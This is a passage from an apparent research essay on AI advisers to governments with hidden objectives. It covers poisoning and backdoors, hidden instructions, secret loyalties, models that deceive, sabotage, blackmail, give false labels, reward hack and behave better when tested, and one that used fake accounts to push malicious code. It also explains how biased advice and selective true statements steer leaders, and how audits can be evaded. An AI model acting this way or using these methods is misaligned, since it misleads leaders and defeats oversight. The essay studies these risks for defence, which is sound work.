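In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

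For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At 0.1%, the share in one earlier study, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. A state could write either number, but 250 would be much easier to get past a filter.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the models tested were much smaller than today's leading ones, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex policy in a leading model. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Teaching a model to exaggerate one country's hostility, only in a crisis and only by a believable amount, would presumably be much harder.

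Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that behaved well until a trigger appeared, such as a date in a particular year. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. But Hubinger's team had full control of the models, so their experiment shows that a backdoor can last but does not show that an outsider could plant one.

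An outsider has since done something similar to a model in public use. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around R1's safety restrictions. The researcher did this alone, although removing restrictions is easier than giving a model an aim. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens what another model reads or writes. An attacker who could not corrupt the adviser might therefore corrupt the classifier that screens it.

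Armed forces give attackers another opportunity to poison a model when they adapt a commercial one using their own data. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage at this stage too. They also noted that developers often get such data from contractors, whom a foreign intelligence service could infiltrate.

Someone who wanted to influence a crisis would also have to choose a trigger. Testers may set off a common trigger by accident, but a rare one may never appear in the classified papers the adviser reads. A loyalty that needs no trigger would avoid this problem. Banerjee and Aarne consider such a loyalty the most dangerous form of tampering, and a general political bias the least dangerous, because ordinary tests can reveal the bias. In June 2026 they judged that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might soon be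 able to. Gemini's behaviour in the simulated research project suggests that some models can already hide what they are doing within a single task.

### False material and hidden instructions

An adversary may find it easier to corrupt the model's inputs than to tamper with the model itself. The adversary could publish false articles, park decoy vehicles where satellites will photograph them, send false signals to sensors or hide instructions in a document that the model will process.

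The leader began with a 30% estimate that the neighbour was preparing to attack. Suppose a news report of reservists being called up is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming. One such report should raise the estimate to about 46%, and five independent reports to about 93%. Now suppose a third country wants a war, invents one story and gets it published in five places. An adviser that treats the five reports as independent will push the leader's estimate far past the 50% threshold for mobilising.

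This is manipulation without a hidden objective, because the aim belongs to the third country, not the model. If staff delete the five articles, the estimate goes back to 30%. Auditors examining the model would find nothing wrong. Honest human analysts would make the same mistake if they believed the articles were independent. Staff would have to trace the articles to their source to catch the manipulation.

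Hidden instructions are a less clear case of a hidden objective. If a model follows an instruction that an enemy has hidden in an intercepted memo, it is pursuing the enemy's aim, and its output may not reveal this to the user. But the aim normally lasts only while the memo is in the model's context, unless the system saves the instruction and retrieves it later.

States deceived each other's observers long before AI, and AI models now in use are known to be vulnerable to hidden instructions. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports that it resisted such instructions somewhat less well than the previous version. The review suggests that Anthropic had dropped some of the relevant training because that training encouraged dishonesty. Removing one possible source of hidden objectives can evidently make another more likely. There is no public account of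 anyone manipulating an AI model in these ways to steer a decision about war.

### A lean that everyone has forgotten

An AI adviser's objective can become hidden even if nobody tries to hide it. A ministry might order a system that puts an alliance first, or that assumes a neighbouring country cannot be trusted, and write this into the contract. Three years later, most of the officials who signed the contract may have moved to other jobs. Their successors, unaware of this requirement, may read the adviser's view of the neighbour as a neutral finding.

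It takes little effort to bias a model in this way. Elbaum and Panter made one much less aggressive with a short instruction. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as directives in a developer's published rules, but that secret loyalties require technical defences. However, scrutiny works only if people can read the directive and know that it still applies, and very few people can do so if it is on a classified network.

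Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who openly demand loyalty. In one of their scenarios, a head of state insists as tensions rise that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train it to follow both the law and the leader, without deciding which takes priority. An adviser trained this way might play down legal objections to whatever the leader proposed. This scenario is invented, and there seems to be no research on whether officials forget what instructions their AI advisers have been given. But organisations do lose track of important facts, as the American military did with the analyst's 2019 warning about the school at Minab.

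### Models compared with human insiders

Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that governments should extend their rules for trusted staff who might do harm to AI models. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, defines insider risk as a combination of authorised access and actions that could damage national security, whether or not the insider intends harm. Models already have access to classified networks, and GenAI.mil alone has reached over 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have also committed sabotage, leaked information, attempted blackmail and lied to overseers. Apollo concludes that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. Most of the existing rules refer only to "a person", according to Apollo, which recommends that governments test models before use and monitor them continuously.

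This definition does not require bad intent, so it covers ordinary mistakes as well as all the routes to a hidden objective. That suits a security office that wants to limit damage from any cause, but it means a model can count as an insider risk without having an objective of its own. Apollo itself cautions that misbehaviour in adversarial experiments does not necessarily carry over to real use.

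A human spy usually works in one office, but copies of one model could work in every ministry and share the same aim, which is another reason "functionally indistinguishable" is too strong. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, a 2024 essay, describes a hypothetical case in which copies inside the US government pass secrets to China. One copy persuades an official to share a secret and hides it in a routine message. A second copy, which has internet access, realises what the message is for and posts the secret where others will find it.

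In some ways a model is easier to watch than a person. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* notes that human agents can think privately and meet their contacts outside work, but an employer can record what a model writes and leave it no private channel. Staff can also give a model the same problem a thousand times with small changes, which they could not do with a suspected spy. Many models begin each task with no memory of the last, so one with a months-long plan would have to store it somewhere or work it out again each time.

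Background checks are harder to apply to a model than to a person. Investigators can look at a person's debts, family and foreign contacts. For a model, the closest equivalents are its training data and the record of how its developer trained it, and the government buying the model may never see either.

### Doubts about lasting goals

Nobody has shown that an AI adviser used by a government had a lasting, hidden political goal. In the experiments, researchers either trained the behaviour into a model or designed a situation to provoke it.

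In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that training accidents will produce dramatic goals. Many of the usual examples come from very simple systems. One system was rewarded for leaving few dry tomato plants in view, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad argues that a modern language model understands human wishes far too well to make such mistakes. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

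A model can understand what people want and still not do it. In the labelling experiment, some models worked out the correct answer and then gave the other one. Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Trying to do that would require a far more extreme goal than adding 20 points to one estimate.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports "no sign of unexpected coherent goals". The same model gave false labels in 85.6% of attempts. Both findings could be right, because the model may have had no plan of its own and still have changed its answer when the prompt stated that a true one would lead to something it had learned to oppose. A sceptic could fairly call this a good value misapplied, and point out that the false labels mostly disappeared when the stated consequence was reversed. But when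 the question is whether a neighbouring country is about to attack, the consequences are fairly obvious even if nobody states them.

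## How a biased adviser changes a leader's decision

A leader can read all of an adviser's report, reason about it correctly and still make the decision the adviser wanted. Economists have calculated how much an adviser with a stake in the outcome can influence a decision in this way. Their models describe people, but the calculations apply just as well to an AI adviser that is biased towards war, whatever the cause.

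### Persuading a careful leader

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The same numbers fit the leader who thinks an attack is 30% likely and will mobilise at 50%.

Suppose the leader's adviser favours mobilisation whether or not an attack is coming. If the adviser reveals everything, the leader mobilises in 30% of such crises. If it reveals nothing, the leader stays at 30% and never mobilises. The adviser can do better with a warning system that always gives a warning before an attack and also gives one in 3/7 of the cases where no attack is coming. In 100 crises of this kind, the results would be:

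| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser warns | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Adviser gives the all-clear | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A leader who knows exactly how the system works can calculate what a warning is worth with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

Every warning puts the leader's probability estimate at exactly 50%, just enough to justify mobilising. The leader therefore mobilises in 60% of crises, twice as often as with full information, despite knowing that the adviser designed the system to get that result.

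This works because Bayes' rule restricts only the leader's average estimate, which must equal the starting 30%. The leader's estimate is 50% in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to 30%. The adviser loses nothing by making every all-clear completely reliable, since the leader would not have mobilised at 30% anyway.

This adviser never misses an attack, so staff who judged it by missed attacks would find no errors. Its errors are all mobilisations that weren't needed, and this is hard to prove because when no attack follows, people can always argue that the mobilisation deterred one.

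The leader makes the right choice in 70 of the 100 crises, as would a leader who had no adviser and never mobilised. Following the advice leads to 30 false alarms instead of 30 missed attacks. If a needless mobilisation is as bad as an attack on an unready country, the advice benefits only the adviser.

If the leader's starting estimate is *p* and the threshold for acting is a higher value *t*, the adviser can persuade the leader to act in at most a share *p*/*t* of cases. With a starting estimate of 30% and a threshold of 80%, the adviser could persuade the leader to mobilise in at most 37.5% of crises, with false alarms in about 11% of the quiet ones. If the leader started at 45% with a threshold of 50%, the maximum would be 90%. A biased adviser therefore has the most influence over a leader who is already close to acting.

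### A leader who trusts too much

The calculation assumes that the leader knows the adviser's reporting rule and that the adviser can't depart from it after seeing the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is sometimes realistic, since American prosecutors, for example, must disclose important evidence that helps the accused. They also prove that no other form of communication would give the adviser a larger gain. But that limit on the adviser's gain holds only if the leader understands what the adviser is doing.

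Suppose instead that the leader believes the adviser gives false warnings in only 10% of quiet cases. A warning then seems to justify an estimate of 81% (0.3/0.37), so the adviser no longer has to limit its false alarms and can warn every time. The leader mobilises in all 100 crises and is right in 30 of them, while a leader with no adviser is right in 70.

A leader who expected warnings in 37% of crises would eventually notice if the adviser warned every time. A more patient adviser could keep to the earlier rate of 60%. Over ten crises, the leader would expect about four warnings and get six on average. An adviser as honest as the leader believed this one to be would still give six or more warnings about 12% of the time, so even ten crises, more than most leaders face, would not show reliably whether the adviser was biased.

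A leader may suspect that an adviser is compromised without knowing whether it is. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies reports that are independent with some probability and are otherwise secretly rewritten by an interested party. Suppose a leader starts with a 30% estimate that an attack is coming and will mobilise if the estimate reaches 50%. An honest adviser warns when, and only when, an attack is coming, while a compromised one always warns. If the leader puts the chance of compromise at 10%, a warning raises the estimate to 81%. Once that chance passes 3/7, or about 43%, a warning no longer justifies mobilising. If the decision is so grave that the leader needs to be 90% sure, the limit falls to about 5%, so a small suspicion can make even an honest adviser's warnings useless.

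Suspicion can also improve the advice. In an example by Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state uses a central bank's report to persuade a firm to invest. If the firm knows the report is independent, the head of state can commission a vague one, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If there is a one-third chance that the head of state has rewritten the report, only a fully revealing official report will persuade the firm to make a large investment, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. A ministry's doubts might similarly lead a supplier to reveal more of the evidence behind its model's estimates. This would help little if the supplier did not know about the model's hidden objective, because the evidence it revealed might also be slanted.

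### When advice is cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) drops the assumption that the adviser commits to a rule. The adviser sees the evidence first and then chooses what to say, and no message carries a direct penalty. Economists call this cheap talk. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of an adviser who favours intervention more than the president does and therefore describes every conflict as more serious than it is.

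In the standard example, the severity of a threat lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The leader wants the response to match the severity, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance from the response they want:

leader's loss = (response − severity)²

adviser's loss = (response − severity − bias)²

If the bias is 0.05 and the leader takes exact figures at face value, an adviser who sees a severity of 0.40 will report 0.45. The leader will learn to subtract something, the adviser will add more, and exact figures will no longer be informative.

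Vaguer reports can still be credible. If the adviser can only say which of a few bands the severity falls in, exaggerating means claiming a higher band, which may produce a bigger response than even the adviser wants. For the adviser to have no reason to exaggerate, each band must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 here. With three bands, the lengths are *a*, *a* + 0.2 and *a* + 0.4. They add up to 1, so *a* is about 0.133, and the cut-points are about 0.133 and 0.467.

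The leader responds to each message with the midpoint of its band, about 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An adviser who sees a severity of exactly 0.467 wants a response of 0.517. That is halfway between 0.3 and 0.733, so exaggerating brings no benefit.

In general, an adviser can send *k* useful messages only if the bias is below 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)). The limit for four messages is about 0.042, so an adviser with a bias of 0.05 can send at most three. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the adviser can't send even two, and the leader learns nothing.

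The highest band covers more than half of the scale, and the lowest covers about an eighth. A leader who knows that the adviser leans towards force therefore learns a lot from its reassurances and much less from its warnings.

Trusting the adviser works better in this model than in the mobilisation example. With three messages, a suspicious leader's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, compared with 0.29 for a leader who gets no advice. A leader who accepted the adviser's inflated figures would be off by only 0.05, so deferring works better than careful suspicion when the bias is small. The examples differ because this adviser wants a stronger response only when the threat is greater, whereas the other favoured mobilisation whatever the facts. A leader who doesn't know which kind of adviser wrote the briefing can't tell whether deferring is sensible.

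*Lecture 4*, a set of slides on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), covers other cases. If the adviser's interests are directly opposed to the leader's, the leader can learn nothing from what the adviser says. But an adviser can be believable on matters where it has nothing to gain by lying. For example, a seller who has two products and wants to sell either one can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an adviser determined to bring about mobilisation may have no reason to lie about which of two borders is more exposed. It could build a record of accurate advice on such questions and still mislead the leader about whether to mobilise.

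### How well the theory fits an AI adviser

A language model can fit the assumption of a fixed reporting rule better than a human adviser. While the model and its instructions stay the same, staff can run it on thousands of invented crises and measure how often it gives a false warning. Staff would learn little from these tests if the model could recognise them and follow a different rule in a real crisis.

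The persuasion model also assumes that the adviser knows the leader's starting estimate and threshold. If the leader's threshold were 55%, warnings that raised the leader's estimate only to 50% would never lead to mobilisation. An adviser unsure of the threshold would have to give fewer false alarms. If the adviser gave warnings in 2/7 of quiet cases, each warning would raise the leader's estimate to 60%, and the leader would mobilise in 50% of crises. Human advisers must guess a leader's threshold too, but an AI model that drafts the leader's speeches and summarises every meeting may have much more evidence of it.

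Both basic models assume that the leader knows which way the adviser leans. This assumption fits AI advisers worst, because a hidden objective would conceal the lean. The leader may also have good reason to think the adviser is honest, since most AI advisers may well be. And real leaders do not apply Bayes' rule exactly.

In these models, the adviser also sends one signal about one question. An AI adviser writes whole briefings, and staff can check parts of them against photographs or intercepts. Checking makes lies risky, but it helps much less against a briefing that misleads using only true statements.

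### Steering with true statements

The simplest way for an adviser to steer a leader with true statements is to choose which ones to report. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence about the neighbour's intentions. Five are each twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming, and five are each twice as likely if it isn't. Together they cancel out, so the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack should stay at 30%. If the adviser leaves out two of the reassuring pieces, the estimate rises to 63%. Staff could check the remaining eight and find them all accurate.

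An adviser can frame the same troop movements as more or less threatening by reporting either a 35% chance of attack or a 65% chance of peace. The order and length of the options in a briefing matter too. If full mobilisation comes first and takes up a page, a private warning may look like a half-measure.

An adviser can give a reasonable estimate and still mislead a leader about how certain it is. Suppose the evidence supports any probability from 25% to 55%. An adviser that favours mobilisation can report 55% and leave out the range, while one that opposes it can say that the evidence is too thin to act on. An adviser can also omit an option, such as the neutral observers in the earlier example.

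Small biases can add up if many offices use the same model. Suppose five departments each send the leader a paper, and in each the model makes the evidence for an attack look 1.2 times as strong as it is. One such paper would raise the leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 34%, which no reviewer would find remarkable. If the leader treats all five papers as independent, the estimate rises to about 52%.

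An adviser can also bias its advice only when doing so would change the decision. Suppose a leader acts when their estimate of success is at least 50%, and that across many decisions their honest estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Raising the estimate by 10 points changes the decision only when the honest estimate is between 40% and 50%, or about a tenth of the time. An adviser that always raised it would have an average bias of about 10 points, which staff could find. An adviser that raised it only in those cases would change just as many decisions with an average bias of 1 point, which would be harder to find.

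### Experiments with manipulative agents

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment on how well such steering works on people. In a task somewhat like staff work, people made fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without help, while a model tried to steer them to the wrong answer without arousing suspicion. Only the most aggressive version of the model made correct decisions less common, and it also made people more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect.

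Many participants noticed the sabotage, some by checking the model's work. Others accepted its advice without question, so Anthropic suggested that apathy or excessive trust might explain the mistakes better than skilful manipulation. The experiment was small and used models that are now long out of date. David Duvenaud, who led the research, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* that most people doubted such sabotage was a serious concern with that generation of models, but that it is hard to prove something impossible.

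Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found much larger effects. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. A neutral agent tried to help users, while a manipulative agent had a hidden aim to steer them towards a harmful option. A third agent had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

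| Share of cases in which people moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems | Financial problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral agent | 12.8% | 28.3% |
| Manipulative agent | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Manipulative agent with tactics | 41.5% | 59.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures from its table, but the table's figures match the reported effect sizes. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people are easier to mislead about money because they see AI as objective on questions with numbers. This would matter for a leader reading percentages, but the evidence for it is weak. Even with the neutral agent, people moved to harmful options more often on financial problems than on emotional ones, and the manipulative agent raised the two rates by similar amounts, 33 percentage points for financial problems and about 30 for emotional ones.

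Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, so a model with a harmful aim may not need instructions on how to manipulate. People also found the manipulative agents useful. In the financial problems, 87% called the manipulative agent without the list helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral agent. Only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent without the list, and 29% did for the agent with it, although the researchers did not ask about this directly.

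Participants may have been easier to influence than the business decision-makers in Anthropic's experiment because they had less to check the advice against and, since their choices were hypothetical, nothing to lose. A leader's position partly resembles both experiments, because there are usually documents to check but they can't settle what the neighbour will do.

### Marking manipulation as it happens

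If people often fail to notice manipulation, software might point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of an interface that does this. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics they felt unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful belief.

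About half of the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a marked reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true the harmful belief was on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a single conversation with a fairly cheap model. Without the interface, their average rating rose by 15.3 points, from about 37 to 53, moving from doubt to slight belief. With the interface's warnings, it rose by 3.3 points, or 78% less.

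Participants with the interface were much less likely to think the chatbot had good intentions, but the interface had less effect on their plans to act on its advice. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs. Even with the labels in front of them, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and went along with it without resistance in 40.5%.

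A government would find this interface hard to copy. Its labels came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and aim it would use, and a model with a real hidden objective might not write an honest plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics such as flattery and false urgency from the text alone. Two researchers who labelled 100 replies agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. Omitted evidence would presumably be even harder to spot, because it leaves nothing in the text to highlight.

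The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warnings help people distinguish good advice from bad or simply make them distrust all of it. The researchers did not test the single notice at the start separately from the labels, so the notice may have caused much of the warnings' effect. A warning on every briefing might protect a leader from a manipulative adviser but also lead them to dismiss a true report of an attack.

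### What the persuasion studies add

Studies of political persuasion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 percentage points on average. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than short written messages by the same models.

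Giving people information persuaded them more than psychological techniques such as telling stories or appealing to their moral values. Models told to focus on information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on information. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

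This is worrying for anyone who relies on briefings, because good briefings are also dense with facts. If a persuasive adviser is also less accurate, staff might catch it by checking a sample of its claims. That would not work against an adviser that misled only by selecting among true statements.

Hackenburg and colleagues also showed that a persuader does not need a leading model. They trained a second model to predict which reply would change a user's mind most, and used it to choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A government with a modest budget could use the same method.

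AI can affect what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour. Its measures included whether people donated a bonus payment and how hard they worked at a clicking task to raise money.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence that these studies exaggerate the danger. The researchers built a chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), equivalent to a change of about 1 percentage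 point in support for a $1,500 monthly payment. A single openly persuasive conversation with users from another group moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. Five weeks in, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, but 40% of users never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its average effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So lack of opportunity does not explain the whole difference. A passing remark, at most one per conversation, seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

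Velez and colleagues also ran an intermediate test, in which they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, the chatbot secretly gave a favourable view of social media. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This test is closer to an AI adviser's situation, because a leader who asks for a paper on the neighbour's army has already chosen the subject, and the adviser does not have to wait for a chance to raise it.

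### From volunteers to leaders

None of these experiments involved a head of government or a general. Most participants were members of the public with little at stake, whereas a leader has a staff and much more to lose.

Waiting should also help. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect on a leader faded at the same rate, an estimate pushed from 30% to 55% would fall to about 40% after a month, below the threshold for mobilisation. But this helps only if the leader can wait. An order to mobilise takes effect within days, and the neighbour's response may then make the original warning look correct.

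Rival advisers may be a stronger protection, but the persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this because their participants mostly heard one side, from a single chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four chatbots with a human advocate, but the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and no participant got both a chatbot and the video. A defence minister who has opposed mobilisation for years and can argue back in the cabinet room is a far more serious rival, though the minister's papers may come from the same model that advises the leader.

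Leaders also differ from the volunteers in ways that could make them easier to steer. They have already seen the adviser do well on smaller matters, and they usually read a summary instead of having a conversation, which gives them fewer chances to notice evasive answers. The adviser also only has to change an estimate, not a leader's political convictions, which are probably much firmer than most people's views on basic income.

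An AI adviser would probably struggle to talk a determined leader into or out of a war against the advice of a well-informed cabinet. It would have a much better chance with an undecided leader who had only a few hours and relied on staff who had all read the same summary. A much smaller shift than those measured in the laboratory might then be enough. Five points would move a leader from 45% to 50%, and that is a third of the average shift that Smith and colleagues measured in people who talked to their chatbot without the warnings.

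## Finding out whether a model has a hidden objective

A leader can seldom tell from a briefing whether the model behind it has a hidden objective, so someone has to examine the model itself, ideally before a ministry depends on it. In an alignment audit, investigators search a model's behaviour, training and internal workings for goals that nobody intended. So far, developers have done most of this work on their own models and decided how much to publish.

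### What auditors look at

Auditors usually begin by putting the model into hundreds of invented situations and looking for patterns of behaviour that its developer did not want. For a model that advises on foreign affairs, they might describe the same troop movements on ten different borders and check whether its estimate of the danger rises whenever one particular country would gain from a war. Writing and reading enough of these scenes by hand would take too long, so in Anthropic's audits one model invents the scenes and plays the user, and another scores the results.

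They also search the training data. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6, describes manual spot checks and automatic filters that cover much, but not all, of the data. The company expects these to catch flagrantly harmful examples and large batches of suspicious ones. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their simple backdoor would not be a large batch. Anthropic also used an older Claude model to score each training task from 0 to 100 for how much it might reward a model for seeking power or influence. Apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none scored above 18.

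Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) describes a test in which the model had to do an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When the model reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task, so a monitor could easily catch it.

Finally, auditors can look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces arrays of numbers, and a tool called a sparse autoencoder splits these into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. If a feature linked to pleasing a grader is active while the model answers a question about troop movements, the auditors have a reason to investigate further. A model's internal activity is probably harder to fake than its answers, but researchers can interpret only part of it.

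### A planted objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the second model that rates answers during training. The researchers gave the model invented documents about flaws in such scoring models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It then began to exploit flaws it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

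Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internal activity and training data, and they combined searches of both with attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. A ministry that buys a commercial model through a contractor will often have the same limited access as the fourth team.

The experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the model may have been unusually hard or easy to catch. Anthropic says it had to use heavy-handed training to plant the objective, and then intensive extra training to stop the model from readily confessing it. This makes it less likely that an accident in training would produce a well-hidden objective. The finding is less reassuring about a secret loyalty that someone plants deliberately, because that person can do the extra training too.

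Researchers have since tried to automate the search. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. AuditBench, a benchmark released in 2026, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it denies when asked. One is a secret loyalty to a country. Success in finding a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it, and models given extra training not to confess were harder to detect. Some tools that worked well on their own gave the auditing agent little help.

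Audits that examined only the models' answers also failed to detect the secret loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's Qwen models, though an auditor with a short list of likely beneficiaries would have had a better chance of finding it.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models offered to governments have a hidden objective, and that an audit raises a false alarm about 5% of the others. If the audit catches a share *c* of hidden objectives, the chance that a model has one after a clean result is

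0.01 × (1 − *c*) / (0.01 × (1 − *c*) + 0.99 × 0.95)

The value of the result depends mostly on *c*:

| | Audit catches 90% | Audit catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Chance of a hidden objective after an alarm | 15% | 6% |

The better audit removes about nine-tenths of the original risk, and the weaker one only about a quarter. After either audit, a supplier could truthfully say that its model had passed an alignment audit.

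Even with the better audit, most alarms would be false, because sound models are so much more common than models with hidden objectives. A ministry should therefore investigate further after a single alarm rather than reject the model.

Repeating a weak audit could help. After seven clean results from the audit that catches 30% of hidden objectives, the chance that a model has one would fall to about 0.1%, although about 30% of models without one would fail at least one of the seven audits. But this works only if each audit has an independent chance of catching the problem. If the first audit missed a hidden objective because the model recognised the test, the next six may well miss it for the same reason.

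The 1% is invented, and the catch rates are uncertain because researchers can measure them only on models in which they planted the objective.

### Models that recognise tests

A model with a hidden objective would have the most reason to behave well when it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that many of its test prompts, though probably not most, showed signs of not coming from real use. It also said its pilot report did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly because those models were more aware of being tested.

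Knowing that it is being tested can change how much a model cheats. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic took a version of Claude Opus that it had deliberately trained to reward hack and gave it programming problems that it could not solve honestly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, the model cheated significantly less when researchers told it that the problems were a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that passing the test required honesty. The same information had no significant effect on the model from before that training. An auditor who compared the two models only in an obvious test would therefore have underestimated the difference between them.

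The reasons for improved behaviour are harder to identify in ordinary models. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that it was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. The difference matters to a ministry choosing a model, because only better training would make the model safer in a real crisis.

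Catch rates are also misleading when models can recognise tests. Suppose an audit catches 90% of hidden objectives in models that don't recognise tests, but half of the models with hidden objectives do recognise them and behave perfectly. The audit then catches only 45% overall. If the risk of a hidden objective was 1% before the audit, a clean result leaves it at about 0.6%, more than five times the 0.1% the auditors would calculate. Mowshowitz similarly objects to Anthropic's view that test awareness only partly undermines its audits, because it probably undermines them much more for a dangerously misaligned model than for an ordinary one.

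Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models treated real systems as the simulation their instructions described. An AI adviser that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might recommend force more freely, as if nobody could get hurt.

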